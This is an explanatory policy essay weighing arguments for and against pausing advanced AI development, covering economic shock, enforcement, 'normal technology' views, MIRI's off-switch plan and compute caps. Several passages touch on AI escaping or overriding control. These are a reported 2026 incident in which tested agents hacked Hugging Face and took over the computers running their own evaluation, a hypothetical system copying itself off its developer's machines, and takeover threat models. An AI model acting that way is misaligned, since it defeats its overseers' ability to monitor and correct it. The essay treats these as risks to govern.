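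Critics of the March 2023 open letter pointed out that it would have paused AI training but not chip development. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in graphics chips, the kind used to train AI, doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a company that resumed training after a ten-year pause could use 16 times as much computing power for the same money. After twenty years, it could use 256 times as much.

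Without a pause, developers would make the same progress over many generations of models. They could correct the faults in each generation before building the next, and use trusted older models to check newer ones. After a pause, they might make that progress in one or two steps, with little time to notice that something had gone wrong.

Existing models could also improve during the pause. Many do better when they can try several answers and check their own work, and cheaper chips would let them do more of this. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that a pause would necessarily reduce competition. Companies might compete even harder for customers before training resumed, and governments might push research as close as possible to the pause's limit.

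The 2023 critics also expected a pause to hurt safety research by returning it to pre-2020 conditions. Researchers then had no general-purpose language models to study and relied mostly on theory and small experiments, much of which later proved of little use.

The case against a pause was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have left researchers with much less to study than a pause in 2026 would, because models are increasingly able to complete complex tasks without human direction. Bostrom favours a late pause partly for this reason. He also worries that pausing too early would seem pointless and make people less willing to support another pause when it mattered.

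Supporters of a pause reply that it can cover hardware too. Bostrom acknowledges that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to ban the computing infrastructure for advanced AI, along with research into better algorithms. The ten-year plan would also restrict new chips. Governments could end a pause gradually by raising the legal limit on computing power a little each year, so that developers would still build the intermediate models. The 2023 critics doubted that politicians would manage this in an orderly way, because the decision to end the pause would become a political fight.

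Ideas are harder to control than chips. A researcher could work out a better training method on paper or on a small computer and keep it until the ban ended, so a pause on hardware would reduce the overhang without eliminating it. The jump when the ban ended might still be modest, because researchers often need large experiments to discover which ideas work, and the ban would prevent those.

The fear of an overhang also conflicts with the fear of an economic slump. Chipmakers can afford to improve their chips so quickly partly because AI companies spend enormous sums on them. If a pause destroyed this demand for chips, hardware would improve more slowly, leaving less of an overhang. If the demand survived, unused hardware would pile up, but the economy would escape much of the shock.

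### What a sudden stop would do to the economy

AI investment supported the world economy in 2026 by offsetting some of the damage from expensive energy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast global growth of 3.1% for the year despite a rise of nearly 41% in the price of oil, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The benefits were uneven, however, and 32 countries accounted for 95% of global growth.

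If governments suddenly banned the training of more capable models, spending on data centres would fall first. Companies would still need computers to run the models they already had, but they would cancel many of the buildings planned for training. Forecasts of what the largest data-centre builders will spend in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion in about seven months, according to reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, a Greek summary of the Bank of England's July 2026 stability report.

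Share prices would fall at almost the same time, because investors have paid for profits they expect from better models and wider use. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, compared with about a quarter in 2022. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the long-term earnings forecasts behind these prices "highly uncertain". The forecasts depend on companies finishing their data centres, continuing to raise money, and persuading the rest of the economy to adopt AI. A pause would immediately cast doubt on the first two.

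Debt could spread the losses more widely. AI-related borrowers had issued around $450 billion of debt by early September 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. JP Morgan analysts expected debt to finance about $4.1 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2030. Morgan Stanley analysts expected private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets) to finance about $700 billion of data-centre spending in 2026–28. Outsiders cannot easily see who would bear the losses on such loans.

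Some AI financing is also circular. A large technology company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's chips or computing services. The investor then records revenue that depends on its own investment. If the developer had to stop training, the investor could lose both a customer and the value of its stake. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank describes AI financing as "complex, circular and opaque" and thinks this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread.

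Builders, electricians and chip factory workers would be among the first to lose their jobs in a pause. Workers in shops and restaurants would follow if households spent less as their savings shrank. Exporters would suffer too. The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said that trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 8.3% for all global trade (*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt*, 2026).

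The IMF has estimated the effects of a similar shock, in which disappointing profits or productivity cause AI investment to fall sharply and asset prices to drop steeply. Together, these falls would cut global output by 1.1% and American output by 1.8% by 2028. Even then, an IMF official thought a global recession was unlikely. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that a sharp fall in AI shares could take as much as 2.2 percentage points off British GDP. Nearly half of that loss would come from turmoil in bond markets and about a third from falling share prices.

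These losses would be serious, but far smaller than those of the 1930s. The IMF expected the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, so its scenario would reduce American output by less than a year's growth. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about one percentage point for every two points that output falls below trend. Roughly one more American worker in a hundred would therefore be out of work, whereas a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933.

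Markets have already been through smaller shocks. AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, and investors who had bought with borrowed money made the fall worse by selling. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that the Bank found no spillover into core markets, and that AI shares swung wildly over fears that development might slow down. In October, South Korea's main share index lost 5.5% in a day. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major indices fell by about 4–6% in the three months to late November, again with limited effects elsewhere. A fall in share prices can cost investors a great deal without closing a bank or putting many people out of work.

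A ban could still be worse than the IMF's scenario. Disappointed investors cut spending gradually and return when prices are low enough, but a ban could stop some projects overnight, and lower interest rates would not restart them. However, in the IMF's scenario AI earns less than investors hoped, whereas a pause would let companies keep selling their existing models. Many of the largest companies also earn money from advertising, phones or ordinary software.

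The greatest danger is that a ban would coincide with other trouble. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) describes an IMF warning about high government borrowing costs and the war in the Middle East as well as AI. Governments normally borrow to protect people in a slump, and that would be harder if lenders were already nervous. Some governments' budget plans also assume that AI will increase growth, so a ban might weaken public finances just when governments needed money for unemployment benefits and bank rescues. Bostrom fears political damage too, because people who expect a poorer future may come to see the world as a fight over limited resources. Mass unemployment and a banking collapse would be severe disruption, but several things would have to fail at once to cause them.

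Governments could reduce the shock by announcing a pause well in advance, letting companies finish data centres for existing models, and supporting workers who lost their jobs. Advance notice would give investors time to adjust, but it would also give developers time to rush through one last round of training. Refusing to pause wouldn't remove the financial danger, since the slump in the IMF's scenario begins without a pause. If borrowing keeps growing as JP Morgan's analysts expect, a pause in 2030 would put far more debt at risk than one in 2026. The economic argument is therefore a stronger case for preparing a pause carefully than for never attempting one.

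### The cost of enforcing a long ban

Some pauses would need hardly any enforcement. A leading company could use its lead over its rivals to do extra safety work, and the pause would end by itself when one of them caught up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority. But in early 2026 he thought any such lead was a few months, so this kind of pause would be short.

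A ban lasting decades would need much closer supervision. Inspectors might begin with a few giant data centres, but as training became cheaper, they would have to watch smaller and smaller ones. In the extreme case, people might be able to run dangerous models on home computers, and governments would then have to monitor those computers or accept that the ban no longer worked. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarian government among the dangers, much as critics of a pause did in 2023.

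Counting chips might not be enough even in the early years. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* explains that a developer might disguise training as the ordinary use of a finished model, since both are computation. If the rules allowed safety research but banned work on capabilities, inspectors would also have to judge what each project was for, which is difficult because the same experiment can often serve both purposes. They would therefore need access to companies' code and researchers' plans, and whoever controlled that access would learn a great deal about an extremely valuable technology.

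In one of Barak's scenarios, advanced AI ends up reserved for a "chosen few". Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but limited damage, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from public use. Companies keep using them for AI research, and the government keeps using them for national security. China responds with its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Citizens, journalists and courts would have weaker AI than the officials they are supposed to check.

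A pause would make a coup easier mainly if it exempted armies and security agencies, which would move the most powerful systems out of public view. If nobody could train a more capable model, governments and citizens would have the same technology as before. Bostrom thinks a strict international ban could avoid some of this danger, but it would require stronger enforcement and leave nowhere in the world for development to continue. A weaker ban would favour states that refused to join or secretly cheated, which is why many opponents fear that China would overtake the United States.

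A pause could also protect the companies that were already ahead. Barak compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which preserved the special position of states that had already tested nuclear weapons. Governments judged that inequality acceptable to limit the spread of the bomb. He thinks a similar arrangement would be harder to justify for AI because it has so many peaceful uses. Barak works at OpenAI, one of the leading companies that a pause might protect.

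A pause meant to be temporary might never end. People often put off something frightening when the moment arrives, even if they sincerely agreed to the date. Bostrom adds that the officials in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have little personal reason to hurry. By the time they were old, younger officials with the same reasons for delay might have replaced them. A treaty could set an end date or specify safety tests that systems must pass, but officials could extend the date or keep making the tests harder.

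Supporters of a pause reply that monitoring specialised chips is very different from monitoring everyone's private life. This is convincing while advanced training needs enormous data centres, but decades of technical progress could make it less so. Supporters can also point out that a race might produce secrecy, surveillance and concentrated power even without a ban. Barak himself wants governments to keep a verified pause among their options, and thinks the best reason for one is the hope that safety research would catch up. He was pleasantly surprised by the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, which calls for complete openness about AI research and wide public access to AI. That openness would let outsiders watch the companies and the inspectors, but it would also spread the ideas a cheat would need.

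## The case that society will adjust as it has before

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of progress in AI laboratories is largely separate from the speed of change everywhere else. People arguing for or against a pause usually assume that speeding up the first speeds up the second. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades and with people still in control. If they are right, companies can race to build better models without causing severe disruption, and premise 1 is false.

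### From better models to a changed economy

A better model changes little until companies build products with it, people start using them, and employers reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat these as separate stages that move at different speeds. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan applies the stages to programming. Models improved quickly, and companies turned them into coding agents. Programmers at first accepted more or less whatever the agents wrote, then worked out more careful ways to use them. The last stage, which he calls adaptation, has hardly begun. If agents learn to write huge programs without serious bugs, an office might have software made for its own needs instead of buying a standard product, and many software companies might no longer be needed. He admits this is speculation, but he expects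 any reorganisation on that scale to take decades.

Methods can improve fast when researchers can test them entirely on computers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but they took more than two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars learn by crashing on public roads. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two causes of delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may refuse to be test subjects while the system still has faults. Hospitals have had similar trouble with AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which have often failed in real use, according to Prospect.

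Even where mistakes are less dangerous, product developers need knowledge that organisations have never written down. An experienced clerk may know which customers always pay late and which rules the manager ignores, but no model can learn that from the company's files. Privacy concerns discourage firms from sharing the data they have, and regulations in medicine and law often prohibit productive uses of AI. Narayanan thinks many of these rules exist for good reasons and will need careful revision.

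People can also have access to a technology without using it much. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers cost far more, and these figures don't measure how many hours people spend using either technology.

The main precedent is the electrification of factories. Before electricity, a large steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which brought little improvement. The economist Paul David found that the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The benefits appeared once manufacturers realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. This gave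 workers more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained them. Narayanan thinks companies that want AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees are repeating the factory owners' mistake.

### People in charge of the machines

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of most jobs to consist of directing and checking AI, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan divides software engineering into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for failures. AI mostly speeds up writing the code. Even if it wrote all the code instantly, the same engineers could finish at most one and a half times as many projects, unless AI also helped with the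 other two parts.

He and Kapoor think the idea of superintelligence is incoherent as people usually describe it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can define intelligence across species well enough to justify the familiar picture, which puts mice, humans and future machines on a single scale with the machines far ahead. They think the relevant quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Since they regard AI as another tool, they think an AI system acting alone should be compared with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent.

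Chess is a difficult case for their argument, because a player with a computer's help can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They reply that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. When one does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers use a narrow automatic system for the fastest part and leave people in charge of the whole. In other fields, chance limits how well any person or machine can do. No system could predict the weather exactly a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow until they change the outcome. Narayanan believes that people are already close to such limits in a surprising number of tasks.

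The weather example shows that limits exist, but gives little indication of how close people are to them in, say, drug design or business strategy. If these fields came to resemble chess, a manager "in control" of an AI system would only be approving its decisions. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the entire dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. theahura sees no reason why it couldn't, and suggests that companies could pay people to be recorded at work and train models on the recordings. The recordings would capture some of the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down.

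Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely. They disagree with people like Aguirre, who thinks nobody could control superintelligence, about where to intervene. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop the systems from gaining power. Narayanan says that if AI owned companies and hired and fired people, the damage to human dignity and democracy would already be catastrophic, even if the AI had perfectly good goals.

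Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same future, but they expect competition to cause it through many small decisions that each seem sensible. Narayanan answers that people will have to prevent it through policy and politics, which he expects to be hard. His optimism therefore depends on voters and governments making an effort that competition will discourage.

### Resilience instead of restriction

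Slow adoption of AI offers no protection against someone who wants to use it to do harm. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will affect jobs slowly, but worries that it could quickly become dangerous in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

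They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, patching faults faster and paying people who reported new ones, and governments didn't restrict computers. Programs that search for software faults far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The same approach to AI would mean using it to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before criminals do. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products more effectively and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

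Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting the models would be much less effective. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the basic techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To preserve even that gap, a government might have to license new models, ban companies from releasing them for download, and eventually control what researchers share. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective. They can accept milder measures, such as tests before release that give defenders time to prepare.

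The two authors admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an executive order against a few companies is quicker and more satisfying. Their argument about misuse is also in tension with their argument about diffusion. If organisations take decades to adapt to AI, a small hospital will probably be slow to use it for defence, while a criminal can use it within weeks.

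### Could the decades shrink?

AI may be able to help a company redesign its own work, whereas electricity couldn't help a factory owner work out how to redesign the factory. A capable model could study the company's records, propose a new way of working, write the software and train the staff. It would also run on computers and networks that most companies already have. Mounk adds that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, so they would have no old ways of working to convert.

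Some delays would remain. Clinical trials of a new treatment can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, however quickly an AI system designs the treatment. The argument from such delays is strong for medicine and driving, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is harder to defend for routine office work, where a company can try something new and reverse it the following week if it fails.

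In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, objects more generally that it expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan replies that companies could mean very different things by the term. At one extreme, a model suggests small changes to its design and a program keeps the ones that work, which researchers have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects the near-term version to improve things that a computer can check, such as speed, and to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

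His own team has tried to measure AI's research ability by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have studied but not yet published results on. This way, the agents can't look up the answer and the researchers can judge the work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, agents could not yet do open-ended AI research in August 2026, though the evidence came from only two case studies.

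The original essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but AI capabilities have grown quickly since then. By 2026 Narayanan was telling Mounk that AI wrote most of the code, although companies still employed plenty of engineers. He attributes much of the remaining gap to reliability. One agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Another might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. Most tests give both agents the same score. His team measured reliability separately in models released over about two years and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen dramatically.

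The theory is hard to test because slow economic change fits it whether models improve quickly or slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost a tautology. One possible test is whether a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025–26. A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would greatly revise his view if one did. In July 2026, Narayanan still thought that an agent could be only two of three things: general-purpose, fully automated, and suitable for high-stakes work.

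He has narrowed his claim in one respect. The 2025 essay said the argument for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In the 2026 keynote, he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denies that any laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Sudden harm within slow change

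An economy might take thirty years to absorb AI while one occupation loses most of its work in two years. The 2025 essay said that copywriters and translators had already suffered substantial job losses, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's 2026 statement that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable. The collapse of one small occupation would not overwhelm existing institutions, but the loss of several large ones within a few years might.

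Narayanan believes that retraining and other ordinary policies can help displaced workers because these policies will have time to take effect. Yet he says that policymakers and researchers took well over a decade to respond to the effects of social media. A delay that long would be manageable if a profession declined over thirty years, but if it collapsed in two, most of the help would arrive after the workers had lost their jobs.

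Slow adjustment can also be painful. Narayanan compares AI's impact in scale to the Industrial Revolution, when British workers' wages stagnated for decades in a period known as Engels' pause. Society adjusted, but many workers died before their families saw much benefit. He and Kapoor expect AI to bring some of the same problems as earlier technologies, including inequality, so gradual change would not by itself protect people's livelihoods.

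Resilience is harder to achieve against a catastrophic attack. Companies learned to defend the internet by suffering attacks and fixing the faults those attacks revealed, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone learned how to defend against one. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the safeguards on materials and equipment can be in place beforehand. Their case therefore depends on governments acting before a disaster, which they concede governments have mostly failed to do.

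### If either side is wrong

If governments rely on resilience and AI does begin to improve itself rapidly, they might have no inspectors inside the companies, no legal power to stop a training run and only months to create both. The guide to *AI as Normal Technology* advises policymakers to concentrate on deployment, but a company could use its most dangerous model internally for months before selling it. If people then lost control of AI, they might never regain it.

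If governments restrict AI severely and it turns out to be an ordinary technology, people would wait longer for its benefits, and officials would gain power over what companies may sell and researchers may publish. Hospitals and power grids might also stay poorly defended because everyone had relied on keeping dangerous models out of circulation. Some of these mistakes can be reversed. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some, but courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Other powers last longer, such as FBI surveillance, whose growth Kapoor and Narayanan trace partly to terrorism after the invention of dynamite.

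A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that AI is the dangerous, fast-moving kind, L the harm that restrictions would prevent if it is, and C the harm they would cause if it isn't. Restrictions do more good than harm when

pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + L).

If L is nine times as large as C, restrictions are worthwhile whenever p is above 10%. If L is 99 times as large, 1% is enough. This appears to favour restrictions that would prevent human extinction, since extinction would be incomparably worse than a delay in useful products. But L includes only the harm that restrictions would prevent, so it could be small if they merely postponed the same catastrophe by three months.

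Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to using p, because they think estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. But a government that doesn't estimate p still has to choose a policy, and relying on resilience alone makes sense only if p is low or restrictions wouldn't work.

Much of the preparation would help whether AI developed slowly or quickly, including better-defended hospitals, stricter screening of biological orders and independent audits of AI companies. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments keep their options open because it is deeply uncertain what advanced AI will be able to do. The difficult choice is whether those options should include the power to stop AI training. A government that waits for proof that it needs this power may get it too late, but Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government that already has it will keep finding new reasons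 to use it.

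## The case for stopping before superhuman AI

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI development now, before they agree on whether to use it. It expects the world will then need a halt lasting years or decades. During the halt, people could keep using safe AI while researchers learned how to build stronger systems without losing control of them. If that worked, a halt would be the way out that the pessimistic argument excludes.

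Supporters want the halt to come before superhuman AI because they don't expect progress to pause at the human level. *The Problem*, an essay on the risk of extinction, argues that systems as general as people would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent a fortune on a dangerous model will be under great pressure to use it, and that others will try to steal it. He therefore thinks it is risky to let companies build such a model first and test its safety afterwards.

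### Building the off switch

An off switch would be the technical, legal and institutional means to find dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, shut them down and check that nobody has restarted them. Inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and what they are computing, and some legitimate authority would need the right to order a shutdown. MIRI's governance team develops the plan in its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which proposes several levels of shutdown so that governments could deal with a narrow threat without stopping everything. A first version of the switch might cover only the United States.

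The plan is far from finished. The agenda lists about 400 research questions, including whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow, and the team admits it still has no detailed design for the switch.

Governments can agree more easily to build the ability to halt AI development than to halt it. Those that disagree about the risk of extinction may still agree that they should be able to stop a dangerous technology, and the monitoring this requires would also help them against terrorists. But they can't put off building this ability indefinitely. Tracking advanced AI chips is promising today because only a few companies make them, and MIRI expects it to become much less promising if production spreads. Models that anyone can download create a similar problem, since no authority can recall them.

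Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep finding reasons to use such a power, and that fear applies to this plan. MIRI's team replies that the danger is greatest when one country controls the switch, and proposes a treaty that gives every member the same duties. Even so, the team rates the risk of lasting authoritarian rule under its own plan as medium.

The halt could have three stages. In an emergency, governments would first contain the immediate danger, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow while they set up inspections and negotiated a treaty. The third stage would be a moratorium that might last decades. If the United States had a large lead, it could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate. Giving up part of its lead would also show other countries that it took the danger seriously.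 If its lead were small, it would have to stop at the same time as China.

### The four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares this plan with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It rates each for the risk of losing control of AI, of misuse by criminals or terrorists, of war between great powers, and of "lock-in", meaning a dictatorship or some other harmful condition that nobody can later undo.

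| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to dominate every other country. The agenda lists seven ways this could fail. China might overtake the United States, terrorists might obtain the technology, or a rival might start a war. The project might also hit technical limits, lose control of its models, fail to turn its lead into dominance, or abuse the power it won. If, for illustration, it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each failure, it would have only about a 21% chance of avoiding all seven. MIRI also doubts that a victory would last, because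 the models would eventually hold the power themselves.

Under light-touch regulation, companies keep making most of the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience here. MIRI's team is pessimistic about resilience because engineered diseases seem much easier to make than to defend against. It also expects governments to take more control once private companies have systems that could produce new weapons of mass destruction.

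In the sabotage scenario, each great power keeps its rivals' AI weak by threatening to attack any project that goes too far. AI companies would need security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let foreign governments monitor and interfere with their work. Countries might need inspection agreements to see each other's projects clearly enough, and by then they would have built much of an off switch anyway.

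These ratings are too favorable to the halt because they depend on how the team describes each scenario. The team rates a halt that the whole world joins and enforces, but an attempt at a national project that will probably fail. It mentions the difficulty of achieving a halt only in a separate list of drawbacks. If China or the United States refused to join, the risks of war and of losing control would both be higher than the table shows. The comparison supports the claim that a working halt would be safer than the alternatives, but governments also need to know how likely they are to achieve one.

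### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people expect political support for a halt to come from a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near miss that convinces governments of a much greater danger. For example, an AI system might slowly gather money and computing power, or try to escape human control and fail. MIRI thinks waiting for a warning shot is a mistake, because nothing guarantees that a small disaster will come before an irreversible one.

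A warning can also fail to persuade. People who already fear AI may see an incident as proof, while others see an ordinary software fault. A government may then fix that fault without addressing the underlying danger. The team suggests staging harmless demonstrations of dangerous behaviour so that officials don't have to learn from a real emergency. It also recognises that false alarms would be harmful.

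Two events in 2026 came close to being warning shots. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the American government responded with voluntary reviews of new models. It later used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a scaled-back version of it, which forced Anthropic to disable both. The government could therefore take a model out of use quickly without a purpose-built off switch, but the controls did not stop anyone from training new models.

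In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes how the agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. AI development did not halt after the attack, and by November both OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*.

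Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks an attempt could succeed as early as 2027. He warns that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds, since the systems might be better than their opponents at hacking and persuasion. He proposes slowing development now, until governments and companies have the security and rules they need to slow it sharply later. This is close to the argument for an off switch, but he does not call for an immediate halt.

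### Tools without AGI

A halt needs rules for what people may still build. Aguirre would allow Tool AI, which may be highly autonomous, general or intelligent, but not all three. A self-driving car acts on its own but does only one job. A program that plays Go better than any human can't do anything else. A very knowledgeable assistant is general, but if it only answers questions, people still decide what to do with the answers.

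Aguirre would enforce this boundary partly by limiting computation, which he measures in FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The law would then impose two hard caps:

- No more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total could go into a model's output. This was more than any existing system had used when he wrote in March 2025.
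- No system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, this is the output of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The first cap limits how capable a model can become, and the second limits how fast it can run. A computer running at the maximum speed would use up the training allowance in 10 million seconds, or just under four months. Governments could raise or lower the caps as they learned more.

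The chips could help with enforcement. Each would carry a secret key for signing messages, and inspectors could work out its location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Other features would prevent a chip from connecting to unapproved ones, or make it stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its permission.

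Aguirre doesn't expect caps to prevent every dangerous form of AGI, so he adds legal liability. Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had taken care, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Legislatures could pass a liability law fairly quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Licences and safety standards would follow later.

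The caps would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ FLOP what had taken nearly 10²⁹. Regulators would have to cut the cap about a hundredfold to keep capabilities at the same level. Aguirre accepts this and defends the caps as a way to gain time.

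The three properties are also hard to keep apart. Aguirre admits that pushing one of them very far tends to increase the others, and that an extremely capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous agent. He called tools "probably" manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of early 2025, but Mythos and the agents that attacked Hugging Face suggest that the frontier has since moved well beyond that point. A government that adopted his plan now might have to withdraw some existing models as well as prevent new ones.

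### Would tools still disrupt work?

Aguirre expects AI tools to replace far fewer workers outright than AGI would, but he still thinks "huge labor displacement" is likely over years. To prevent widespread hardship, he would give everyone a basic income or a share of assets, and encourage people to value work that depends on human contact.

He defends stopping at AI tools by citing a model by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators. In it, wages rise and then collapse as automation spreads, much as they do in Kulveit and colleagues' model. Stopping before AGI is supposed to keep the economy in the phase where wages are still rising.

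It is hard to know where the peak is. A cap on computation doesn't measure how many tasks employers can automate, and several narrow tools might together do most of an accountant's job even if none came close to AGI. A cap set too high would do little to protect wages. Preventing AGI would remove the most extreme threat to livelihoods, but it would therefore be an off-ramp only if governments also supported the people who lost their work.

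### The argument from handing over control

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in December 2026 that nobody has a good plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies in effect plan to let AI systems take charge and hope for a good result, which critics call "handoverism". Since he finds the alternatives no better, he concludes that the only acceptable way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence.

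OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture of Dean Ball's own views, not the company's, describes the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues also fear. In Ball's example, AI systems do nearly all of a company's work better than people can, so its owners have a strong reason to remove any manager who slows the company by insisting on approving each decision.

Some safety researchers already plan for a handover of control to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats this as one of the main strategies for managing AI risk, on the grounds that keeping decisions in human hands becomes uncompetitive and controlling very capable systems becomes infeasible. Under this strategy, AI systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions.

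As an alternative, Barak has proposed that people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. The trustworthy systems would have to stay far enough ahead that no misaligned system could endanger the world. He agrees that this won't happen on the present path. Mowshowitz points out that the plan needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

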